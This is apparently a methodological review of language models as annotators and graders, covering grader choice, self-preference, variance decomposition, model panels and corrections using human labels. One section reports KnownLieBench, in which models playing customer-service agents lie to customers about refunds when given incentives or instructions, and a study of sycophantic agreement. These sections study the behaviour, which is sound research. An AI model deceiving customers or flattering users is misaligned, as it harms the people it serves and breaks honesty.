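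Some of these changes may reflect the format of the answers more than the models' judgement. The largest gain from examples was DeepSeek R1's on environmental damage, where F1 rose from 0.39 to 0.68. But its accuracy fell from 94.8% to 93.7%, and its kappa stayed at 0.64. F1 in this study is the average of a separate score for each category. If the software treats a malformed answer as a new category, that category scores zero and lowers the average, even if nearly all the other answers are right.

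The results for economic news support this explanation. The 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 had an accuracy of 69% and an F1 of 0.07. With two categories, an accuracy of 69% implies an F1 of at least about 0.4, so the F1 average probably included many invalid categories. The rule that turns output into labels can therefore make a model look much worse than it is. Baumann and colleagues limited this problem by excluding combinations of model, task and prompt in which more than 1% of answers were invalid.

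McLaren and colleagues also found that models with the same name can be built on different vendors' base models. The 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek R1 are based on Meta's Llama, while the 14-billion and 32-billion versions are based on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Moving from the 8-billion to the 14-billion version therefore changes the base model's vendor as well as the model's size.

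McLaren and colleagues ran each configuration once, at default temperatures between 0.6 and 1, so differences of 0.03 or 0.04 in F1 could be ordinary variation between runs. They measured agreement with human labels but did not test any hypotheses. Their results show that a prompt can help one model and harm another, but not how often this would change a study's conclusion.

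## The choice of grading model in tests of AI systems

Most of the texts in the studies so far were written by people, but companies and researchers who test AI systems also use language models to label other models' answers. A multiple-choice test needs only an answer key, but someone has to read a free-form answer to decide whether it is harmful, false or better than a rival's. A large test produces thousands of such answers, so a language model, called the grader or judge, often reads them. A published result such as "this model gives harmful answers to 5% of requests" is then an estimate calculated from the grader's labels, so it depends on the grader's configuration as well as on the tested model.

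### The same answers under different graders

Researchers can isolate the grader's effect by storing the tested models' answers and having several graders label them. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) does this for an honesty test called KnownLieBench. The tested model plays a customer-service agent. It first answers a neutral question, which shows whether it knows what the customer is owed, for example a refund. It then talks to a simulated customer, either with a business incentive to withhold the refund or with an explicit instruction to deny it.

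GPT-5.1 graded the dialogues in the main study. Four other graders then labelled stored dialogues from three open-weight models. The table shows how each grader's labels compare with human labels on 60 separate items, and how the deception rates it found compare with GPT-5.1's.

| Grader | Cohen's kappa with human labels | Average change in deception rate | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.82 | – | – |
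| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.88 | 6.8 points | 16.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.81 | 3.4 points | 10.4 points |
| DeepSeek ("deepseek-chat") | 0.77 | 6.4 points | 20.3 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.72 | 4.6 points | 14.6 points |

Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed best with people, yet its deception rates were on average the furthest from GPT-5.1's. Part of the gap arose because the software counted Haiku's malformed records as "no lie". Without those records, the average gap was 5.4 points.

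Whichever model did the grading, the measured rate of lying was higher under explicit instruction than under the incentive alone. With GPT-5.1 as the grader, the rates across fifteen models were 63% under instruction and 22% under the incentive, a difference too large for a change of grader to eliminate. A five-point difference between two models would be much more likely to disappear with a different grader.

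*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) studied sycophancy, which it defines as agreeing with a user who should be corrected or challenged. Three models graded the same 28,402 responses. Gemini 3 Flash Preview labelled 42.1% of them sycophantic, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 32.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 30.6%. The largest gap was between the two Gemini models, which come from the same vendor. Claude and Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar overall rates but disagreed on 25% of the responses.

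In a separate check, the study's grader matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 examples. Two graders that each matched people 92% of the time could disagree on at most 16% of responses, but each pair of the three graders disagreed on 22% to 29%, so at least one grader in each pair must have matched people less than 92% of the time on these responses. The main finding, that people tended to prefer the more agreeable of two responses, still held in each of three datasets with all three graders.

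The instructions to the grader can matter more than the choice of model. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' answers to 400 requests from HarmBench, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers using twelve prompts that shared one definition of harm. Across the prompts, the harmful-response rate for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%.

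Zhang also divided the twelve prompts among three graders. GLM-5 labelled 14.2% of answers harmful on average, compared with 8.6% for MiniMax M2 and 7.9% for Sonnet. However, GLM-5 received the four prompts that also produced the highest rates with Sonnet. Sonnet's average with those four prompts was about 17%, so GLM-5 was the more lenient of the two. Without human labels, Zhang could not determine which prompt or grader was right.

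Grading models give nearly the same verdicts on some tests. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), GPT-5.4 graded nine models' answers to 22 cybersecurity tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then regraded the same stored answers. The two agreed on 99.6% of verdicts, and no model's score changed by more than 0.22 points. At least one of these tasks accepts only a letter or "true" or "false", so grading it takes much less interpretation than judging whether an answer is sycophantic or harmful.

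### Self-preference

Self-preference is a grader's tendency to favour its own answers, or those of other models in its family. It is hard to measure, because a model may rank its own answers first simply because they are the best. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, avoid this problem by comparing different graders' rankings of the same answer:

self-preference = average rank from the other graders − rank from the model that wrote the answer

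Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question from 1 (best) to 8, without being told which model wrote each one. The average ranks below follow from the win rates and differences reported in the study.

| Model | Average rank from the other seven graders | Average rank from itself | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
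| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.7 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.3 |

All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. This could change the winner of a test, since the eight graders together put Claude Opus 5 first, but GPT-5.6 Terra would have won if it had been the only grader. The graders did not have the models' names, so hiding the names is not enough to prevent self-preference. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names on 200 questions, self-preference fell by 0.09 places.

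These results don't show that the models' rankings of their own answers were wrong. A model may write answers that meet the standard it later applies as a grader, and that standard could be better than the other graders'. Only a comparison with doctors' judgements could show whether it is, and the doctors had not finished their review.

Models' preference for their own answers extends to answers from related models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from four open-weight model families, and no model graded its own answers. Counting ties as half, answers won 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more of their comparisons with a grader from the same family than with graders from the other three. Yi's answers, for example, won 49.7% of comparisons with a Yi grader and 42.1% with the others. Familiarity may be one reason, because graders assigned a higher probability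 to text from their own family. Accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, though Awuni and colleagues do not treat that as proof of the cause.

Self-preference is a systematic error when a test compares vendors. The size of the error depends on which vendor made the tested model, so adding more questions would not remove it.

Self-preference does not appear in every test. In *SecRespond* (2026), which grades responses to computer break-ins against a detailed rubric, none of the three graders gave noticeably higher scores to models from its own family. But a rubric alone may not prevent self-preference. Ansari and colleagues gave their graders five criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, and removing them barely changed the result. Criteria that a grader can check against facts may leave less room for self-preference than a general judgement of quality, but these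 studies did not test that explanation directly.

### Three sources of variance in a score

A model's score can vary for three reasons even when the questions stay the same. The tested model may give a different answer when asked again, the grader may give a different verdict on the same answer, and another grader may apply a different standard. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, separate these sources mathematically. A simplified version of their formula for a test with one grader is

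variance of the score = A/(n × m) + V/(n × m × r) + G

Here n is the number of questions, m the number of answers per question, and r the number of verdicts per answer. A is the variance between the tested model's answers to one question, and V the variance between one grader's verdicts on one answer. G is the variance between the scores that different graders would converge to after unlimited repetition. Collecting more answers or verdicts does not reduce G.

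Suppose a safety test has 400 questions, with A = 0.06 and V = 0.04. The harmful-response rate would settle at 10%, 14% or 18%, depending on which of three suitable graders is used, and the researcher picks one at random. The middle columns show each source's variance in squared percentage points.

| Design | Answers | Verdicts | Choice of grader | Standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
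| One answer per question, one verdict | 1.5 | 1.0 | 10.7 | 3.6 points |
| One answer per question, ten verdicts | 1.5 | 0.1 | 10.7 | 3.5 points |
| Ten answers per question, one verdict each | 0.15 | 0.1 | 10.7 | 3.3 points |

Taking ten verdicts from the same grader removes nearly all the variance between verdicts but barely changes the total variance. It can also make the score look more certain than it is. A laboratory that counts only the first two sources of variance would report a margin of about 2.5 points either way. It might report 18% with the strictest grader and 10% with the most lenient for the same model, and the two ranges would not overlap.

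Real tests show a similar pattern. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), the variance from collecting new answers was 1.6 to 3.1 times the variance from rerunning the graders. *MÖVE* (2026), a test for the German public sector, reports that scores from different graders were two to four times as spread out as scores from repeated runs of one grader.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) analysed 141 responses from a safety test called AILuminate. The choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreements between graders over particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Variation between repeated calls contributed less than 0.5%, and the grader's temperature had a negligible effect. Single scores can still be noisy. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), 44.7% of their variance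 came from repeated calls about the same question. Averaging over many questions reduces this noise but not the effect of a grader's strictness.

### Comparing reports that used different graders

A grader's general strictness doesn't affect how models rank within one report, but it does distort comparisons of scores between reports that used different graders. Zhu and colleagues had five models answer the 80 questions in MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and grade the answers from 1 to 10. The table shows two of the models and two of the graders.

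| Tested model | Score from Llama 3.3 70B | Score from GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.06 | 7.91 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.39 | 6.09 |

Both graders, Llama and GPT-5.2, scored Claude higher than Qwen. But a reader who compared Llama's score for Qwen in one report with GPT-5.2's score for Claude in another would conclude that Qwen was better.

Updating a grader can cause the same problem. In *MUSE* (2026), GPT-4o labeled 12.1% of 190 conversation turns as complying with a harmful request, while GPT-5.2 labeled 4.7% of the same turns that way. OpenAI warns in its GPT-5.6 system card, a safety report published with the model, that its graders change over time and that readers should generally not compare the results directly with scores from earlier cards.

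Readers can compare the direction of a large effect, such as the increase in lying under explicit instruction, more safely than they can compare close rankings. When Zhu and colleagues repeatedly drew one grader at random for MT-Bench, that grader's top model differed from the full panel's in 51% of draws.

Regrading can put two reports that used different grading models on the same scale. If both laboratories kept the answers they tested, one grader can label all of them. Repeating this with the other grader shows whether the comparison depends on the grader, for example because a grader favors its own answers.

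If only one laboratory kept its model's answers, the other laboratory's grader can regrade them. Suppose the first report gives model X a harmful-response rate of 20%, and the second gives model Y 12%. The first laboratory shares 500 of X's answers, 100 of which its grader labelled harmful. The second laboratory's grader labels 50 of those 100 harmful, along with 5 of the other 400. X's rate under the second grader is therefore 11%, which is one point below Y's rate instead of eight points above it.

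The shared set can also help convert the score of a third model, Z, whose answers nobody kept. If the first grader gave Z a rate of 10%, the second would be expected to give it

0.50 × 10% + 0.0125 × 90% = 6.1%

The conversion uses the factors 0.50 and 0.0125 because the second grader labelled as harmful 50% of the X answers that the first grader had labelled harmful, and 1.25% of those it had labelled not harmful. The conversion works only if the two graders would disagree about Z's answers at the same rates as about X's. Those rates may differ if Z comes from the same vendor as one of the graders.

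Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, show that for some changes of grader, the old grader's scores can't be converted into the new grader's. They had older and newer versions of several models score the same research proposals.

- GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, and the two put 33% of proposals on opposite sides of a cut-off. Adjusting the scores with a small shared set reduced this to 19%.
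- Gemma 4 ranked the proposals differently from Gemma 3. A conversion based only on the old score can't restore the new order, so the new grader has to score the proposals itself.
- Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, so its scores could no longer distinguish between them. Zhang and Yang advise against using such a grader.

One proposal is to check for problems with about 200 grading calls on a fixed set before switching to a new version of the grading model. A laboratory that saves the old grader's labels for this set can compare the two versions even after the vendor withdraws the old one. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports losing access to one of its graders during the study. *Who Drifted* (2026) adds human labels to the fixed set, so a laboratory can also check whether the new grader agrees with people more or less than the old one did.

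## Averaging over runs, prompts and models

Researchers who can't tell which configuration is best can use several and average the results. What this removes depends on what they vary. Suppose a researcher asks for a negativity score from 0 to 100, and careful human readers would give the hospital statement 40. One model returns 56, which breaks down as follows:

56 = 40 + 10 (error common to all models) + 8 (this model) − 5 (this wording of the prompt) + 3 (this run)

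Averaging over many runs removes the 3 points due to variation between runs and leaves 53. Averaging over many wordings as well removes the −5 due to the prompt's wording and raises the score to 58, which is further from the human reading than the single response was. Averaging over many models too removes the 8 points due to the choice of model and leaves 50. The last 10 points remain however many requests the researcher sends. The three to five runs that Wang and Wang recommend reduce only the variation between runs.

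Categories need more care, because a majority vote can give a different result from an average. In the earlier example of 100 statements that each had a probability of 0.6 of being labelled "negative", one run at a temperature of 1 gave about 60 negative labels. Taking the majority label for each statement over five runs raises the count to about 68, and with more runs it approaches the 100 that greedy decoding gives. Averaging the counts from the separate runs keeps the result at about 60.

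### Two formulas for reliability

Generalizability theory, which researchers in educational testing use to separate the sources of variation in scores, shows how much averaging helps. Boustanifar and Mansouri applied it to their earnings calls. If T, M and C are the variances of the text, model and combination effects, the average of k models has two reliabilities:

reliability of rankings = T / (T + C/k)

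reliability of levels = T / (T + M/k + C/k)

The first formula omits M because model effects do not change the order of the texts. Its result is roughly the correlation to expect between the averages of two separate panels of k models. The second formula is for uses that depend on the level of the scores, such as fixed cut-offs.

As an illustration, the table uses the average shares across the thirteen measures: 34.4% for T, 33.4% for M and 32.2% for C.

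| Models averaged | Reliability of rankings | Reliability of levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

With these shares, four models are enough to reach 0.80, a common benchmark, for rankings, but levels take eight.

The actual measures differ a good deal from this average. The panel of seven models reached 0.80 for rankings on ten of the thirteen measures and for levels on five. The panel for political risk had only five models.

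| Measure | Reliability of rankings | Reliability of levels |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Uncertainty | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Integrity | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Specificity ratio | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Average of all thirteen | 0.84 | 0.72 |

Averaging over more models would be impractical for the worst cases. By the second formula, reliable levels would take 16 models for uncertainty, 28 for integrity and about 100 for the specificity ratio.

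The first formula also shows why researchers should average the models' scores before running a regression, instead of running a regression for each model and averaging the coefficients. If the score is the only predictor and the models' disagreements are random, the true effect is multiplied by the reliability. At a reliability of 0.52, a true effect of 10 appears as about 5.2, and the average of seven such coefficients is still about 5.2. A single regression on the average of the seven scores gives about 8.8.

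### Adding prompts and runs

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, extends the first formula to w wordings of the prompt, k models and r runs:

reliability of rankings = T / (T + W/w + C/k + I/(w × k) + R/(w × k × r))

W is the variance that arises when different wordings rank the texts differently, and C is the variance that arises when different models do. I is the variance from particular pairings of wording and model, and R is the variance from repeated runs. Extra runs shrink only the R term.

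Kishore illustrates this with simulated scores for 120 written requests by learners of English, from three models, four wordings and five runs.

| Design | Requests per text | Reliability of rankings |
|---|---|---|
| One wording, one model, one run | 1 | 0.74 |
| One wording, one model, five runs | 5 | 0.78 |
| Four wordings, one model, one run | 4 | 0.84 |
| One wording, three models, one run | 3 | 0.87 |
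| Two wordings, two models, one run | 4 | 0.88 |
| Four wordings, three models, one run | 12 | 0.93 |

Even unlimited runs of one configuration would reach only 0.80. But chance-corrected agreement between runs was 0.91 to 0.94 for every configuration, so a study that checked only agreement between runs would have looked very reliable.

Kishore chose the variances, so the simulation shows how the method works but can't establish that runs matter least in practice. Some real data suggest that they do. In Henseke and colleagues' ratings of work activities, changing the seed altered the ranking less than changing the wording or the vendor. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) reports that the choice among three prompting strategies contributed little variance compared with other sources.

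The formulas treat the models as a sample from a larger population. A researcher who cares only about the scores of one panel of models can treat its members as fixed, so their lasting disagreements no longer count as error. In Kishore's example, this raises the reliability of the largest design from 0.93 to 0.98, but the scores then describe only what those three models return and may not hold for others.

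### A budget for prompts, samples and models

Camuffo and colleagues propose varying prompts, samples and models, and have published a preliminary draft of a protocol that sets how many of each to use. For tasks with one label per text, they recommend three to five prompt wordings and 20 samples per wording from each of two models, or 120 to 200 requests per text. The minimum is three wordings, with ten samples of each from one model.

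The researcher first combines the samples for each wording, then the results across wordings, then the results across models, using a majority vote for categories and a median or trimmed mean for numbers. Voting at each stage can discard a lot of information. If three models label a text negative in 55%, 55% and 5% of samples, the final label is "negative", although only 38% of all samples were.

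If the models' chance-corrected agreement is below 0.6, Camuffo and colleagues recommend methods that estimate each model's reliability from the pattern of agreement. Below 0.4, they recommend that people review the texts or that the researcher revise the design.

The protocol uses most of its requests for repeated samples, which is hard to justify if variation between runs is small. With Kishore's variances, the minimum of 30 requests per text gives a reliability of 0.85, which is lower than one request to each of three models would give. The smallest recommended number, 120 requests per text, gives 0.91, and so do six requests spread over two wordings and three models. For 10,000 texts, the totals are 1.2 million requests and 60,000. Repeated samples do show how uncertain a model is about each text, but a researcher could collect them for only a few hundred texts.

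#### The demonstrations

Camuffo and colleagues support the protocol with experiments in which a language model chose between two descriptions of business models, usually 20 times per condition at a temperature of 1.

| What changed | Largest shift in the choice |
|---|---|
| Question: which is better written, instead of which is likelier to succeed | 13 points |
| Endorsement by Peter Thiel or Elon Musk instead of an unknown person | 13 points |
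| Role: founder instead of investor | 16 points |
| Wording, with the same intended meaning | 28 points |
| Role: environmental activist instead of founder | 85 points |

The headline range of 12 to 85 percentage points mixes two kinds of change. A founder and an environmental activist may have good reasons to judge a business differently, and good writing differs from likely success. Kishore would call such prompts different instruments, and averaging over them would blur the concept being measured. The relevant figure for averaging is the one for equivalent wordings. Replacing words with synonyms shifted the choice by only 3 points, which was not statistically significant.

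Six models also compared the descriptions 20 times each. Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the first description, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it 15% of the time, and the other four chose it 75% to 85% of the time. Camuffo and colleagues report that the choice of model determined the outcome in 90% of annotations. The 90% figure is weak evidence about other sets of six models, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet's preference was enough to prevent unanimity in most rounds.

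Most of the experiments used the same pair of descriptions, which is their main limitation. More draws give a more precise estimate of how a model handles that pair, but they can't show how often rewording would change labels across thousands of texts. If the two descriptions were nearly equal in quality, the shifts would be unusually large.

### Token probabilities instead of repeated draws

If a host returns token probabilities, researchers can often use them instead of sampling repeatedly. For example, a model might give "negative" a probability of 0.57 and "other" 0.38, with the remaining 0.05 on tokens that are not labels. Dividing each label's probability by 0.95 gives 0.60 and 0.40, the shares of valid labels that many draws would approach at a temperature of 1 with no top-p or other filter. One request then replaces hundreds, although results differ slightly between servers.

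Sun and Zhang (2026), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, prove that this also works when the model writes something before its answer. The probabilities then depend on the preceding words, so the researcher still needs several runs, but averages the probabilities instead of counting the labels. Both averages approach the same value. The probabilities vary less from run to run:

variance of the label = variance of b + average of b × (1 − b)

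Here b is the probability of the label when the model reaches it. Using the probabilities removes the second term, which is the randomness of the final draw.

The saving depends on where the randomness arises. In the earlier example of a reasoning model, half of the paths ended with a probability of 0.98 for "negative" and half with 0.10. The variance of the label is 0.248 and the variance of b is 0.194, so the researcher would still need 78 runs to match the precision of 100 ordinary labels. If the model instead gave its label immediately, with a probability of 0.54 for "negative", a single run would be enough.

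Sun and Zhang tested the method on simulated shopping. GPT-4o chose one of two brands of nappies, or neither, at 16 prices, with 1,000 runs at each price. To estimate price sensitivity to within 10% with 95% confidence, they needed five runs per price when they used probabilities and 93 when they used choices. With GPT-5.2, using probabilities reduced the number of runs about sixfold. GPT-4o usually named a brand within its first few words, so little could vary before the choice. Labelling tasks that ask only for a category are similar, but Sun and Zhang did not test any.

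The proof does not apply at other temperatures, because temperature changes which words come before the label and therefore which label probabilities the researcher sees. Asking the model to state its probabilities in words is not a substitute either. Sun and Zhang found that the stated probabilities differed markedly from the model's actual choices.

Vendors' interfaces are the main obstacle. OpenAI's refusal to provide token probabilities while a model is reasoning goes back to o1-preview, an early reasoning model, according to the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*. Turning off reasoning does not always help:

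- One user reports in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that both models return an empty list when the request also enforces a JSON format. A researcher may have to choose between probabilities and guaranteed valid records.
- In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a request for 20 candidate tokens works with GPT-5.4 but fails with GPT-5.4 mini.
- On Google's forum, Jiri_Podivin, in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, got an error when requesting probabilities from Gemini through an interface that imitates OpenAI's. The reply confirmed that this interface did not yet support them.

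An open-weight model on the researcher's own machine has none of these restrictions.

### Errors that the models share

Averaging helps less if models make the same mistakes, and there is strong evidence that they do. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven vendors three sets of 1,000 questions about the relationship between short texts, such as whether one sentence follows from another. The reference answer was the majority choice of 100 people. Kohli converts the average correlation between the models' errors, c, into a number of independent votes:

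effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

On the first dataset, the correlation c was 0.391, so nine models were equivalent to 9/4.13, or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/c, or about 2.6.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Accuracy of the panel | Accuracy of the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
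| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

Even when all nine models agreed on an MNLI question, they were wrong 9% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for 15 models on legal questions. Their majority vote scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best model. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

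These findings don't contradict the high reliability of the seven-model average. The reliability formulas measure how well a panel reproduces what models in general would return, so T includes any error common to all models. Kishore built such an error into the simulation by making the models' scores, but not the human ones, rise with the length of the text. The average of twelve configurations still had a reliability of 0.93 and a correlation of 0.88 with the human scores, so neither figure revealed the error. Regressing the gap between model and human scores on text length did show it.

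More sophisticated voting doesn't solve this. Methods that infer each model's reliability from agreement usually assume that the models err independently (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026, *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*). When Kohli tried such methods, they closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters.

Without human labels, a researcher doesn't know which model is best, so a panel can still be the sensible choice. On MNLI, the panel's accuracy was 4.5 points above the nine models' average of 67.5%. On political texts, Nakamura and colleagues found that a majority vote across models raised chance-corrected agreement with individual human coders by 0.07. Agreement rose by 0.08 when they instead compared single models with the majority of the human coders.

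### Who is on the panel

An average over models depends on which ones the researcher includes. In Camuffo and colleagues' comparison, six models chose the first description 73% of the time on average. Without Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the average would have been 85%.

Adding models that nearly always give the same score can change the average much more than the rankings. Claude 3 Haiku and Qwen gave nearly every earnings call a political risk score of 0, so adding them to the other five models would lower the average score by about 29% but barely change the order of the calls. A majority vote on whether a call mentions political risk would change more, because a positive result would need four of the other five models instead of three.

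A model whose scores are widely spread has more influence on the average than one whose scores are close together. Putting every model's scores on a common scale before averaging gives each model equal influence on the ranking, but discards information about how high or low each model's scores were.

Mixing vendors is reasonable, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors. It also found more shared errors among accurate models, so choosing only the strongest ones reduces the variety that averaging relies on. Models from different vendors can still make the same mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues applied simple classifiers to the internal activations of open-weight models to judge claims true or false. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share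 of false claims that were classified as true for both models fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

A larger panel of models is not always better. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) used language models to label harmful social media posts about US elections. A vote of three models generally agreed with crowd workers more than single models did, especially when the three came from different families, but a vote of five did slightly worse. Researchers can check how much their result depends on the panel by repeating the analysis with each model left out in turn, though this can't reveal an error that all the models share.

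## Correcting estimates with human labels

Human labels can reveal an error that every model shares, and a few hundred are often enough to remove its average effect from an estimate. Egami and colleagues developed design-based supervised learning to do this. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method of the same name, and *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues, 2024) proposed confidence-driven inference. In all three methods, the model labels every text, people label a random sample, and the researcher adds the average difference between the human and model labels to the model's estimate. Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator.

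### The correction for a share

For a mean or a share, the formula is

corrected estimate = average model label + average of (human label − model label)

The first average covers N texts that only the model has labelled, and the second covers n texts that both the model and people have labelled.

Suppose a model labels 34% of 10,000 texts positive. People label another 500 texts from the same source. On those 500, the model labels 35 negative texts positive and 15 positive texts negative, so it overestimates the positive share by (35 − 15) / 500, or 4 percentage points. The corrected share is 34 − 4 = 30%.

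variance of the estimate = (variance of the model labels)/N + (variance of the differences)/n

Here the variance is 0.224 for the model labels and 0.098 for the differences. Dividing these by 10,000 and 500 gives 0.00002 and 0.00020, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the human sample. The 95% interval is 30% ± 2.9 points. The 500 human labels alone would give ± 4.0 points, and it would take about 960 human labels to match the precision of the corrected estimate.

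Labels from another vendor would give the same share but a different interval. In the table, people and three models label the same texts.

| Labels | Wrongly positive | Missed | Model's share | Corrected share | 95% interval | Interval with tuned weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor A | 7% | 3% | 34% | 30% | ± 2.9 | ± 2.6 |
| Vendor B | 3% | 2% | 31% | 30% | ± 2.2 | ± 2.0 |
| Vendor C | 30% | 10% | 50% | 30% | ± 5.3 | ± 3.9 |
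| Human labels alone | – | – | – | 30% | ± 4.0 | – |

In a real study the three corrected shares would differ slightly by chance, but all would approach the same value as the samples grew.

The width of the corrected estimate's confidence interval depends on how much the differences between the model's labels and the human labels vary from text to text, not on their average. If a model wrongly counts 10% of texts and misses none, the differences have a variance of 0.09. If it wrongly counts 5% and misses another 5%, the variance is 0.10, even though the model's uncorrected share is exactly right.

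Vendor C's labels are so poor that using them makes the interval wider than ignoring them would. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, deal with this by giving the model's labels a weight, λ:

corrected estimate = average human label + λ × (average model label on the N texts − average model label on the n texts)

A weight of 1 gives the original formula, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels. The researcher estimates the best weight from the data. It is about 0.7 for vendor A and 0.2 for vendor C, and the intervals in the last column use these weights. With a reasonably large sample and a tuned weight, even a bad model makes the interval hardly any wider than it would be with human labels alone.

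Egami and colleagues tested their method on 17 labelling tasks, using 100 human labels per task and an older open-weight model, Flan-UL2. The model was 78% accurate at detecting misinformation, and its uncorrected estimate of the share of misinformation was off by 9 percentage points. The correction removed this bias and had a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone. On toxicity, the model was 57% accurate and its uncorrected estimate was off by 35 points. The correction removed that bias too, but its typical error was 4.9 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone, so the model's labels improved the estimate very little.

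### Choosing which texts people label

The formula above assumes that every text is equally likely to enter the human sample. Design-based supervised learning also allows unequal chances, provided the researcher knows each text's probability of selection, π, and none is zero. A text without a human label keeps its predicted label. A text with one gets

corrected label = prediction + (human label − prediction)/π

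A text with a 5% chance of selection stands for 20 texts, so the difference between its human label and its prediction counts 20 times. If the prediction is 1 and the human label is 0, the corrected label is −19. That value is meaningless for the single text, but the average of the corrected labels over the whole collection is right. The researcher can then use the corrected labels as the outcome in a regression.

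The prediction comes from a second statistical model, trained on the human-labelled texts to predict a human label from the language model's label and other information. The researcher fits it on some of the texts and applies it to the others, so that no text's own human label influences its prediction.

Unequal chances of selection let people label more of the texts where the model is likely to be wrong. Gligorić and colleagues ask the model for its confidence in each label, and use the human labels collected so far to estimate how its errors vary with that confidence. They then make each text's chance of selection proportional to the square root of its expected squared error. Labelling only the 500 texts with the lowest confidence would break the method, because the other texts would have no chance of selection.

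Suppose the model is wrong on 2% of 8,000 easy texts and on 30% of 2,000 hard ones. A hard text should then be 3.9 times as likely as an easy one to be chosen for human labeling. With 500 human labels, about half go to the hard texts, compared with 100 if every text is equally likely to be chosen, and reaching the same precision takes about a third fewer labels. In tests on politeness, stance and political bias, the method reduced the number of human labels needed by more than 25% in each case.

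The saving depends on whether the model's stated confidence tracks its accuracy. It did in these three tests, but Boustanifar and Mansouri found that stated confidence did not help identify reliable scores from earnings calls. Misleading confidence could widen the interval, because people would label the wrong texts, but it would not bias the corrected estimate.

### The correction for a regression

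Ludwig and colleagues apply the same idea to a linear regression in which the label is the outcome:

corrected coefficient = coefficient from the model's labels − coefficient from regressing the model's errors on the same variables

The second regression uses only the human-labelled sample, where the errors are known.

In the earlier example of two parties, 30% of party A's statements and 20% of party B's were attacks. Model A found a difference of 5 points instead of 10, and subtracting its error of −5 points gives the true difference. Model B found a difference of 11.5 points, and subtracting its error of 1.5 points also gives 10.

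The interval is wide, however. If model A labels 5,000 statements from each party and people label another 250 from each, the corrected difference is 10 ± 6.2 points. The human labels alone would give ± 7.5 points.

Ludwig and colleagues tested the correction on descriptions of bills in the US Congress, for which trained coders had recorded the policy topic. They repeatedly drew 5,000 bills, used the human labels for only 250 of them and estimated how topics varied with traits of the bill's sponsor. The uncorrected coefficients were often badly biased. The corrected ones were close to unbiased for every model and prompt, and their 95% intervals contained the coefficient estimated from all the human labels about 95% of the time. The corrected coefficients were also more accurate on average than estimates from the 250 human labels alone. Results were similar with only 125 human labels.

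### Estimates without human labels

The same researchers also showed how much estimates can vary when nobody checks the labels. They used five OpenAI models, with nine prompts each, to label news headlines from 2019 about some 6,000 listed companies as positive, negative or neutral. They then related the labels to the companies' share returns over the next one, five and ten days. The coefficients varied widely in size, and sometimes in sign, across models and prompts, even though the headlines and the regression stayed the same. Coefficients for the congressional bills varied similarly.

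Ludwig and colleagues call these differences dramatic. In principle the problem is worse, because a researcher without human labels can't put any useful limit on the error. High accuracy would limit the error somewhat, but researchers need human labels to measure accuracy.

Ludwig and colleagues also reject a statistical way around this, using the labels from one prompt as an instrument for those from another. This standard remedy for noisy measurements treats what the two sets of labels have in common as signal. If both prompts lead the model to read dry remarks as attacks, that shared mistake is treated as signal too.

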